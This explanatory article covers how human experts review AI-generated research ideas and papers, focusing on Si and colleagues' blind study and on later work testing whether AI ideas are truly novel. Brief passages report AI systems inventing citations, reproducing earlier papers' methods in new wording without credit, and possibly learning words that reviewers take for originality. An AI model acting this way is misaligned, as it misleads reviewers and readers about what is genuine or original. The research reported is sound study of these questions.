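# Human expert review of AI-generated research ideas and papers

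## How is research reviewed, and what changes when an AI produced it?

In human expert review of AI-generated research, qualified researchers judge ideas and papers that an AI system produced. Most of it dates from 2024 or later, and most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. The AI systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write prose and computer code. The results matter beyond academic publishing because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

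### Peer review at a machine learning conference

In peer review, researchers assess the work of others in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Three of the largest are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

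ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, just under four for each submission. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all valid submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers during the process, and ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

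Authors upload a paper without their names on it. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, not counting references and technical appendices. Organisers can reject a paper without review for breaking the rules, which is known as desk rejection. Reviewers look through the titles of the remaining papers and bid on those they would like to read, and organisers use the bids to match papers with reviewers. Each paper typically gets three or four reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which cover the main conferences on language processing, define a complete set as three reviews plus one summary review. At ICML in 2026, reviewers had four weeks to write their reviews, and authors received decisions three months after the submission deadline.

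Reviewers write their first reviews independently. They summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions and give scores. At NeurIPS the scores run from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An overall 5 means a technically solid paper with good evaluation and real value to at least one subfield, while a 2 might go to a paper with technical flaws. The scales change, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which form it came from. A 6 is the highest overall score on the current form, but it meant "weak accept" in the NeurIPS guidelines that *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used.

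Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3, "fairly confident", means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details, so a review can be honest and complete without verifying the calculations. ICLR's reviewer guide reduces the task to four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community.

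The authors then reply. At NeurIPS they may write up to 10,000 characters per review, and at ICLR they may also revise the paper. Reviewers can change their scores in response. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the whole exchange, writes a summary called a meta-review, and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs check these decisions for consistency.

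Decisions depend on judgment rather than a formula applied to reviewers' scores. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on scores, and lets them overrule a unanimous panel if they justify it as thoroughly as a full review would. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) states that area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program". Scores and decisions still correlate closely enough that people speak of an acceptance threshold, the average score above which a venue usually accepts a paper.

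### Workshops and main conferences

A workshop is a one-day or two-day meeting on a narrow subject that runs alongside a main conference. NeurIPS chose 102 workshops for 2026 from 454 valid proposals. Each workshop's organisers recruit their own reviewers and set their own standard for acceptance. One of the 2026 workshops, AI-Native Academia, takes papers of up to four pages on its short track and up to nine on its long track, and its organisers promise a decision within a month.

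Workshops usually have a lower bar for acceptance than main conferences, by design. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines describe workshop submissions as work whose ideas "may be only partially supported or in progress". Most workshops are also non-archival, so the paper does not enter a permanent published record and its authors may submit the same work to a main conference later. In one of the sample reviews that ICLR offers as a model, the reviewer faults a submission for building on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected, and calls that earlier paper no basis for further work. A claim that an AI system's paper "passed peer review" can refer to a workshop or a main conference, even though their standards are very different.

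### What the judge has in hand

In studies of AI-generated research, experts have reviewed three different kinds of material. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot would make fewer mistakes if it checked each answer against a list of its past errors.

An **idea proposal** is a written plan for a research project. It describes the problem, the method and the planned experiments, but has no results yet. An expert can use it to judge whether the problem matters, whether the plan is clear and feasible, and whether it resembles anything they have read, but can only guess whether the method will work.

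A **finished paper** adds results. If a table shows the error rate falling from 30% to 22%, the expert can ask whether the comparison was fair and whether the conclusion follows, but has to take the table itself on trust. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires reviewers to open supplementary material.

With **the paper, its code and its logs**, the expert can trace the 22% back to the run that produced it. The system may have tried twelve versions of the method and reported the best one, or the code may never have used the list of past errors. Logs also record decisions that the paper leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues found in their logs that two AI agents had dropped their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours of a six-day project. Reading all this takes far longer than the few hours an ordinary review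 gets.

### Blind review and random assignment

In a blind review, the judge does not know who or what produced the work. Conferences adopted the practice so that a famous name would not help a weak paper. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers and area chairs cannot see who the authors are, but the senior chairs above them can. Authors may still post a named version of the paper online, and a reviewer may come across it. During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and the organisers reset every score to what it had been before the authors replied.

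When some of the work comes from an AI, blinding also keeps reviewers' opinions of AI, good or bad, from affecting their scores. The drawback is that blind reviewers trust an AI's paper as they would a human colleague's, whereas they might look up every reference if they knew a machine wrote it.

Conference reviewers bid for papers, so people who are enthusiastic about a topic tend to end up judging it. If AI systems favour fashionable topics and enthusiasts score generously, AI papers will look better for reasons unrelated to their quality. Experimenters can address this by assigning reviewers at random, which spreads generous and harsh reviewers evenly across AI and human work, apart from chance differences. Giving every reviewer some of each also helps, because each person's scores for AI work can then be compared with the same person's scores for human work.

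### What counts as one data point?

Even a blind, randomised study can mislead if its analysts count the wrong thing. In an invented example, ten reviewers each score four ideas from 1 to 10, two from people and two from a language model. To keep the arithmetic simple, all ten reviewers agree exactly, giving the human ideas 4 and 6 and the model's ideas 5 and 7. The model's ideas average 6, one point more than the human ideas. The analysts then need to work out how likely a gap that wide would be if the two sources were equally good.

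| One data point is | What the analyst compares | Probability of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|
| a review | 20 scores against 20 scores (t-test) | about 4 in 1,000 |
| a reviewer | 10 people, all of whom preferred the model's ideas on average (sign test) | about 2 in 1,000 |
| an idea | 2 ideas against 2 ideas (t-test) | about 55 in 100 |

The scores are the same in every row. Treating each review as a separate data point makes the evidence look strong because it counts each idea ten times, as though ten different ideas had earned that score. Treating each reviewer as a data point answers a narrower question, whether other reviewers would also prefer these two model ideas to these two human ones, and they very probably would. But two ideas of each kind are too few to tell whether the model's next idea will beat the next human idea.

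It is also a problem if a single reviewer scores a hundred ideas, because the scores reflect only one person's taste. A careful study therefore needs many ideas and many reviewers. It also either reports the result under each way of counting or fits a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much ideas differ and how much reviewers differ.

### Automated research systems

An automated research system is software built on language models that chooses a question, runs experiments and writes the paper without human help. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues built in 2024, is an early example and shows the usual sequence. People supplied a template, a short program that trains a small model. A language model proposed research ideas, scored them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discarded any that a literature search showed were too similar to existing work. A coding assistant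 then edited the template and ran the experiments. If a run crashed, the assistant received the error message and tried again, up to four times. After up to five rounds of experiments, the system drafted the paper section by section from its notes and figures, searched for references and produced a formatted document. Finally, an AI reviewer, which was a language model instructed to review papers, wrote a review and gave a score.

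Each paper cost less than $15, and Lu and colleagues reported that the system could produce hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and budgets have grown. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents a research question, web access, $3,000 of language model use and six days.

### What ordinary review takes for granted

Peer review grew up around human authors, and it relies on things that were usually true of them.

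Reviewers take it on good faith that authors ran the experiments they describe and read the papers they cite. But a language model can produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist, without anyone intending to deceive. ICLR found such references in many of its 2026 submissions. It checked references with software, had at least three people look at every flagged paper, and rejected all confirmed cases. Ordinary reviewing does not reliably catch the problem. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero examined 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in the finding, and 51 papers is only about 1% of the total. Still, at least three reviewers had read each of those 51 papers, and a fake reference is among the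 easiest faults to verify, much easier than an experiment that did not happen as described.

Review also relies on papers being hard to produce. A paper used to take a team months, which gave authors a reason to send only work they believed in. When a paper costs $15 to produce, that reason disappears. Some authors have already sent ICLR many near-identical versions of one paper, and in ICLR's response to LLM-generated papers and reviews the organisers announced they were drawing up severe penalties. The low cost also distorts the evidence about AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a developer can submit many machine-written papers, announce the one that gets in and never mention the others.

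Conferences rely on authors to review in return for having their own papers reviewed, and this exchange is also suffering. ICLR reports in its 2027 submission policies that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who helped with reviewing. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers whose authors did review. ICLR says many of the submissions without a reviewing author clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent.

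Finally, review needs an author who can explain the work and take responsibility for it. Reviewers ask why the authors chose one comparison over another, and the reply can change the decision. If an AI system made that choice, the named author may not know the reason. The conferences have responded by holding people responsible. NeurIPS does not allow AI agents to be authors and makes the human authors responsible for every figure and reference. ICML treats submitting low-quality AI-generated content as possible misconduct, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section disclosing their use of AI. The chairs of one NeurIPS track, for papers that argue a position, went further and required substantially human-written text because AI-written papers create "an acute risk for the peer review system" (NeurIPS, 2026).

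### Why the judging falls to experts

Some research tasks can be scored without human judgment. Kirgis and colleagues list tests in which an AI system tries to improve a predefined measure, such as the accuracy of a small model or its own result in a data-analysis contest, and a program computes the score. These tests are objective, repeatable and cheap, but they cover only work whose success can be defined in advance. Much of research doesn't fit that description, because researchers have to choose which hypotheses deserve attention, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognise when an approach has failed and they need to start again.

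Conference review covers open-ended work, but Kirgis and colleagues consider it a weak measure. Reviewers are overstretched and often poorly matched to their papers, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees frequently disagreed. Kirgis and colleagues instead use shadow evaluation, in which an AI works on the research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. These graders know the question in depth, but they also know that an AI did the work, and they may prefer their own approach. Each review also takes them days, so the study covered only two papers. Both methods need experts to read and judge the work, because open-ended research can't be scored automatically.

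## Do experts rate language-model ideas above human ideas?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared idea proposals by 49 natural language processing researchers with proposals by a language model. In blind review, 79 experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. They also rated the model's ideas as more exciting, though that result is less certain. They saw no clear difference in how feasible the ideas were or how well they would work.

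Some other studies of the time used only a few expert reviewers or very short ideas, and others, including Lu and colleagues' work on The AI Scientist, had a language model judge the ideas. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, asked published computer scientists to rate 460 ideas that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had generated from those scientists' own papers. But scores for a model's ideas alone can't show whether a person would have done better, so the ideation study had experts score human and model ideas on the same form.

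### Writers, reviewers and topics

All the ideas concerned prompting, which means wording and sequencing instructions so that a language model performs better without retraining. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Si and colleagues chose this field because researchers can test prompting ideas with little computing power, and they planned to have people carry out some of the ideas afterwards. They took seven topics from conference calls for papers: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual work, factual accuracy, mathematics, and measuring a model's uncertainty.

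Each writer picked one topic, and the researchers matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. Without this matching, a model that produced ideas mostly on dull topics might have scored badly because of its topics alone. Eleven writers chose factual accuracy and ten chose work in many languages, but only four chose bias and four chose mathematics.

Most participants were early in their careers. Of the 49 writers, 36 were PhD students and nine were master's students. Of the 79 reviewers, 63 were PhD students and seven were postdoctoral researchers. Seventy-two of the reviewers had previously reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Twenty-four people did both, for a total of 104 participants, and nobody reviewed their own idea. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si said he wanted to compare the model with average PhD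 students because they were a more reasonable starting point than the best researchers in the field.

Writers had ten days, earned $300 each and promised not to use AI tools. The researchers collected 50 human ideas and dropped one that essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract.

### How the model produced its ideas

Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded by newer models, generated all the AI ideas. Si and colleagues built the model into an agent, a program that calls a language model many times and passes the results of one step to the next.

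The agent began by looking for papers related to a given topic. The model wrote search queries for Semantic Scholar, an online index of research, and could also look up the references of a paper it had found. Once it had 120 papers, it scored each one from 1 to 10 based on whether it was relevant, reported experiments and might inspire new projects.

Next, the model wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas" for each topic. Its instructions contained six examples based on published papers, the titles of all the ideas it had already produced, and a request not to repeat them. Half the time, the instructions also included ten papers picked at random from the 20 highest-scoring, to make the ideas more varied.

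Most of the seed ideas still repeated earlier ones, so the agent had to remove duplicates. A separate program turned each idea into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. The agent removed any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one as a duplicate, which left about 200 ideas per topic.

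The model expanded each surviving idea into a full proposal and compared it with the ten most relevant papers it found. It dropped proposals that matched one of those papers, contradicted themselves, or needed more labour or hardware than a typical university laboratory has. These checks removed only about 1% of the proposals.

Finally, the agent ranked the remaining proposals. Si and colleagues had found that language models were poor at predicting a paper's review scores but better at choosing between two papers. Given one accepted and one rejected submission to ICLR 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The agent therefore ran a Swiss tournament. In each round it paired proposals that had similar scores so far, the model chose the better of the two, and the winner gained a point. Losing proposals stayed in the tournament, so two excellent ideas that met in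 the first round could both still finish near the top. After five rounds every proposal had between 0 and 5 points, and the top-ranked ones on each topic went into the study.

The researchers did not fully trust this ranking, so they added a second set of AI ideas. Si, the first author, read the model's proposals and chose the best himself, without looking at the agent's ranking. Reviewers saw proposals from three sets of 49: human ideas, the agent's top picks, and the AI ideas Si chose. The two AI sets share 17 or 18 ideas (the paper gives both figures), so Si passed over nearly two-thirds of the agent's choices.

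### Making the proposals comparable

The human writers and the AI agent followed the same template, which had sections for a title, the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan in case the method failed. Both also received the same sample proposal.

A language model then rewrote every proposal, human and AI, in one academic style. Si said on The Cognitive Revolution that ungrammatical sentences or a chatty tone would have revealed some of the originals as human-written. The model was told to change only wording and layout, apart from updating the names of some outdated models, and Si checked that the content of each human proposal had been preserved. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

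The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and the rewriting instructions forbade adding or cutting content. A longer proposal may look more thorough, and none of the study's statistical tests adjusted for length.

Reviewers named two preferred topics and received between two and seven proposals at random from within them. Everyone got at least one human idea and one AI idea, and nobody judged an idea from their own institution. Each idea went to between two and four reviewers, who wrote 298 reviews in all. They gave five scores from 1 to 10, each with a written reason:

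- **Novelty:** how far the idea differs from existing work.
- **Excitement:** how much influence the finished project would have.
- **Feasibility:** whether a typical PhD student could carry it out in one or two months, with generous access to commercial language models but little hardware.
- **Expected effectiveness:** how likely the method is to beat existing ones.
- **Overall:** how the idea compares with work at major AI conferences.

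### The scores

The table gives the average of all reviews in each set.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's picks | AI ideas, reranked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a 5 for novelty means that the idea differs from existing ones but not by enough for a new paper, while a 6 means that the differences are probably enough. The average human idea scored just under 5, and the average AI idea scored between 5 and 6. On the overall scale, a 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold of a major conference and a 6 is marginally above it. Even the reranked AI ideas averaged 5.34, closer to 5 than to 6. Reviewers preferred some sets to others, but they did not consider the typical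 proposal in any set good enough for a major conference.

The novelty gap between the human ideas and the agent's picks is a moderate 0.8 points. Scores within each set had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 1.8, more than twice the gap, so many human ideas scored higher than many AI ones.

Si said on The Cognitive Revolution that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI. This is less striking than it sounds, because only 49 of the study's roughly 130 different ideas were human. If the two sources had been equally good, about six of the top ten would still have come from the AI. Each idea's average score also came from at most four reviews, so one generous reviewer could raise it a lot.

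### Three statistical tests

Si and colleagues analysed the scores three times, taking a review, an idea and a reviewer in turn as one data point.

The first test used each review's score as a data point, with 119 reviews for the human ideas and 109 for each AI set. The second used each idea's average score, which left 49 data points per set. Both were Welch's t-tests, which compare two averages without assuming that the scores in the two groups are equally spread out.

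For the third test, the researchers subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas from that reviewer's average for AI ideas, which cancels out general harshness or generosity. The 70 reviewers who scored both human ideas and the agent's picks rated the agent's picks 0.94 points higher for novelty on average.

A study that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by luck alone. The researchers allowed for this with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each probability by the number of comparisons, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the corrected probability of getting each gap by luck. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

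| AI ideas against human ideas | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, agent's picks | below 0.01 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Novelty, reranked | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Excitement, agent's picks | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Excitement, reranked | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Overall, agent's picks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Overall, reranked | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

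Experts rated both sets of AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ideas in all three tests. They also rated the reranked ideas significantly more exciting in all three, but the difference for the agent's own picks was not significant when each idea counted once. Only the reranked ideas had an advantage in overall score, and it narrowly missed significance when each idea counted once. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not differ significantly in any test.

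Si said on The Cognitive Revolution that he and his advisers had agreed not to claim any result that failed even one test, so the paper's headline finding concerns only novelty. The abstract also describes the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility. Their average feasibility scores were lower, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the authors acknowledge that the study was too small to settle the question. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference in effectiveness doesn't show that the two kinds of idea would work equally well.

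In a mixed-effects model that also allowed for differences between topics, the agent's picks scored 0.76 points higher than the human ideas for novelty, and the reranked ideas scored 0.90 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. The model also suggested a small advantage in expected effectiveness for the agent's picks, but none of the three main tests supports that. Differences between reviewers accounted for about twice as much of the variation in novelty scores as differences between ideas, so it is important that the result also held within individual reviewers' scores.

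### What the reviewers wrote

The written comments were consistent with the scores. Reviewers often said that an AI idea was new to them, but they also found recurring faults. Many AI proposals were vague about how the method would work in practice, and some used unsuitable test data. One planned to treat a dataset of plain statements as questions and answers. Others omitted an obvious comparison or relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that a model can reliably spot its own false statements. Another proposed further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although the agent had been instructed to consider feasibility.

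Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research and more practical, but also more incremental. Many of these ideas applied a known technique to a new problem or combined two known techniques. One reviewer wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." After reading all the proposals, Si thought the AI ideas looked "almost weird" beside the papers researchers usually publish.

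Two randomly chosen proposals on uncertainty illustrate the contrast. The human one, *Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers*, splits a long answer into parts, has the model rate its confidence in each part, and combines the ratings. The AI one, *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, has the model solve a problem in five ways and judge how well each solution supports the others, then represents the solutions as a network and computes a confidence score from its shape. Every reviewer gave both proposals a 6 for novelty. All three reviewers of the AI proposal noted that it resembles existing methods that give a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Its overall score still averaged 6, compared with 5.5 for the human proposal.

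Reviewers also sometimes disagreed sharply. *Temporal Dependency Unfolding*, an AI idea for writing programs whose steps must happen in a particular order, received novelty scores of 5, 6 and 10. Its overall scores were 4, 7 and 9, ranging from rejection to strong acceptance. Across the study, reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

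### Few different ideas

The agent's design relied on the model eventually producing some excellent ideas if it wrote thousands of them. This only works if the model keeps producing new ideas, but on average only 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas per topic (5%) were distinct. Most ideas in the early batches were new, and the share then fell steadily until additional batches added almost none.

Even 200 may be too high, because the count depends on where the researchers set the similarity limit. The paper's appendix lists some pairs close to that limit. *Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition* and *Semantic Fractal Decomposition* both break a question into ever smaller parts and estimate confidence at each level. Their similarity was 0.81, just enough to make them duplicates. *Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting* and *Quantum Superposition Prompting* both consider several answers at once, an idea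 borrowed from quantum physics. Their similarity was 0.77, so the researchers counted them as different ideas.

It isn't clear whether the repetition came from the model or the topic. Si said on The Cognitive Revolution that a narrow topic may offer only a limited number of ideas. He added that the team had done little to prevent repetition beyond showing the model the titles of its earlier ideas, and that further training or a different sampling method might produce more variety.

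The novelty scores don't measure how often the model repeats its ideas, because reviewers compared each proposal with the published literature and never saw the thousands of others the model had written. A model with a small stock of ideas can therefore write individual proposals that look new to an expert. Si and colleagues warn that if many researchers used the same model for inspiration, they could end up with very similar projects, which would narrow the range of research.

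### Was it a fair contest?

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. In a survey after the study, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had theirs. On average, writers placed their submission in about the top 43% of all the ideas they had worked on, which is close to typical. Researchers normally choose a project from many candidates and discuss it with colleagues before committing to it. The agent chose its 49 top ideas from roughly 1,400 distinct ones across the seven topics, whereas each writer submitted one.

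The study therefore compared the model's selected ideas with ordinary ideas from PhD students. Si and colleagues accept that the human ideas were probably average by their authors' own standards, so they planned a harder test. In July 2024 they had the agent generate ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, a major NLP conference. They stored these ideas and registered their analysis in advance so that they could later compare the ideas with the papers EMNLP accepted.

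The reranked ideas raise a different concern because Si, the study's first author, chose them. Before the results came in, he expected the AI to win, while his two co-authors expected no difference. He could not influence the reviewers' scores, but he knew the review criteria and was an experienced NLP researcher, so the results for this set describe a model working with one particular expert. The authors present these results as an estimate of how good the AI ideas could be with better selection, and as evidence that even simple cooperation between people and AI can help. The main finding doesn't depend on Si's choices, since the agent's own picks also scored higher for novelty, but the advantage in the overall score does.

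That overall score also had little to do with feasibility. Its correlation with feasibility was only 0.097 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship), compared with 0.854 for excitement, 0.725 for novelty and 0.642 for expected effectiveness. Reviewers may have cared less about feasibility, or they may have considered most of the ideas feasible enough, since feasibility had the highest average of the five scores. Either way, a proposal that was hard to carry out lost almost nothing in its overall score, which helps a source whose ideas sound exciting but leave out practical details.

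The choice of field also limits how far the result generalizes. A prompting idea takes few resources to test and fits on two pages, and much of the field consists of finding new ways to arrange a model's instructions, which a language model may be unusually good at. An idea in biology might depend on what a laboratory's equipment can do, or on a failed experiment that nobody published. Si and colleagues say their method should transfer to other fields but their conclusions might not.

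Another objection is that the AI proposals may only have sounded novel. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model could learn to use words that people associate with originality. The rewriting step reduced differences in style, but the model had instructions not to rename any methods, so names such as *Linguistic Pivot Constellation* stayed in. When the podcast's host raised this objection, Si said the team had not completely ruled it out and planned to analyse the word choices. He argued that only carrying out the ideas would fully answer it, and his team was already recruiting researchers to do that.

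Carrying out an idea shows whether it works, but someone may already have published it. The review form encouraged reviewers to search online and to count anything that appeared before July 2024 as existing work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new. But they spent only about half an hour on each review, including the time to judge the idea's other qualities and write down their reasons. A high novelty score therefore means that an expert did not know of a similar paper and did not find one in a short search.

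## Did later studies confirm that the ideas are new?

A half-hour review can easily miss an earlier paper, so later researchers tested the ideation study's novelty finding in other ways. Some searched for the sources of AI ideas, some asked scientists to rate ideas built on their own papers, and others compared large collections of AI ideas with published research.

### Searching for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to find earlier work that each one resembled. The instructions told the experts to presume plagiarism, which gave them a reason to keep looking after a few failed searches, when a reviewer would usually accept that an idea is new.

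The documents came from the agent in the ideation study and from The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi generated most of them themselves with the agent's method and took the rest from examples that the two teams had published. They therefore tested the same method, but mostly not the ideas that the 79 reviewers had scored.

The experts rated each document's similarity to existing work from 1 to 5:

- **5:** every part of the method corresponds to a part of the method in one or two earlier papers, which Gupta and Pruthi call a one-to-one mapping.
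- **4:** much of the method combines pieces of two or three earlier papers.
- **3:** the method clearly resembles existing ones but doesn't match any small set of papers.
- **2:** the method bears only a slight resemblance to earlier work.
- **1:** the method is completely new.

One AI proposal from the ideation study, *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, maps one-to-one onto an earlier paper. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a method that samples several answers to a question, scores how well each pair agrees, links the answers in a network and computes the model's uncertainty from the network's shape. The proposal, which every reviewer gave a 6 for novelty, follows the same steps in the same order but uses different formulas and vocabulary, so software that looks for copied wording would flag little of it.

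The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the source papers' authors. The study's headline figure of 24% counts only the 12 cases that those authors confirmed. Most of the other documents also resembled existing work to some degree, and only a few looked completely new.

The word "plagiarism" is disputed here. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, an extract from a feature in *Nature*, describes how two researchers from India emailed the AI researcher Byeongjun Park in January 2025 about a machine-written manuscript that relied on his published methods without crediting him. Park thought the manuscript closely resembled his work, but not closely enough to count as plagiarism. The team behind The AI Scientist rejected the accusation and argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that are common among human authors.

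That reply raises the question of whether experts who presumed plagiarism and searched just as hard might also trace many human proposals to earlier papers. The first version of the study could not answer this because it included no human-written documents for comparison. A peer reviewer asked for a control group, and Pruthi and Gupta (2025) told the conference's chairs that they had added an analysis of human-written papers from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and their reviews. Finished papers are an imperfect match for short proposals, though. A closer test would mix AI proposals with human ones written for the same purpose, without telling the experts which were which.

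Even so, missed sources could substantially affect the ideation study's result. The agent's picks averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. Suppose 24% of the agent's picks had a source that the reviewers missed, and that reviewers who knew the source would have scored those ideas 3. The agent's average would fall to about 5.0, removing most of its lead. But the human average would also fall if some of the human ideas had missed sources, so the calculation shows only that missed sources could erase most of the lead.

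### Ideas built on a scientist's own paper

The ideation study and the search for sources both concerned computer science. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied other fields and used a far larger group of judges. They collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or during peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The researchers left out the preprint site that most computer scientists use, partly because companies commonly train language models on its papers.

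For each preprint, a language model extracted the puzzle the authors set out to solve, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses. In one example from the appendix, the puzzle is why groups of poor borrowers repay small loans more reliably than individual borrowers with similar incomes, and the authors' hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models only the puzzle and the background, and asked them for hypotheses. They excluded any case in which a sentence of the puzzle or background was too similar to the authors' hypothesis, since a model could then have copied the answer.

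The 26 models included GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. Nineteen answered directly, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two could also search the web.

The researchers emailed 112,101 authors, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Each participant saw five AI hypotheses based on their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how likely they would be to study each one in a new paper. After removing careless and incomplete answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI in their research. The researchers could not compare the two groups' opinions of AI, which might affect both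 the decision to reply and the scores.

Judging an extension of your own work is very different from judging anonymous proposals by people and machines. An author knows the problem better than almost any outside reviewer, but also has a stake in it and may favour a familiar explanation. The participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey's introduction warned that some might be deliberately weak. Participants also checked the summary of their own hypotheses for accuracy but never scored those hypotheses on the same scales, so the survey can't show whether AI ideas are more or less novel than human ones.

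It also used a narrower definition of novelty. Participants compared each hypothesis with the background text, and a rating of 1 meant that the hypothesis merely rephrased that text. Before they could start, they had to answer a practice question about why students at urban schools do poorly in science. The background mentioned class size, so a hypothesis about class size counted as less novel. The correct answer was a hypothesis that the constant flow of information in cities trains the brain to respond quickly at the expense of slow reasoning, and it was correct whether or not anyone had already published that idea.

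### What the scientists preferred

Average ratings for quality and for willingness to pursue the ideas were near the middle of the scale in every field. Bao and colleagues focused more on why a scientist preferred one AI idea to another. They compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own averages and estimated how much each quality added to willingness to pursue an idea.

Probability mattered most to scientists' willingness to pursue an idea. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point for probability added 0.31 points to willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The ideation study's reviewers seem to have had different priorities, since their overall scores followed novelty closely and feasibility hardly at all. The two studies asked different questions in different fields, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it makes sense that people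 would value surprise when refereeing a proposal and good odds of success when choosing a project that would take up their own time.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity and call it the strongest single influence on willingness, with a coefficient of 1.28. That coefficient is hard to compare with the others because it corresponds to a change from no similarity to a perfect match. A more realistic rise of 0.1 in similarity adds about 0.13 points to willingness, roughly as much as one extra point for novelty. Scientists also rated ideas closer to their own as more probable and feasible but less novel.

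This pattern has at least two explanations. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists may be biased towards their own way of thinking. Or scientists may have chosen their own hypothesis because the evidence favoured it, in which case an AI idea that resembles it is more likely to be true. The effect on willingness remained after the researchers controlled for the probability ratings, which suggests some bias. But a single rating probably doesn't capture everything a scientist knows about an idea's prospects.

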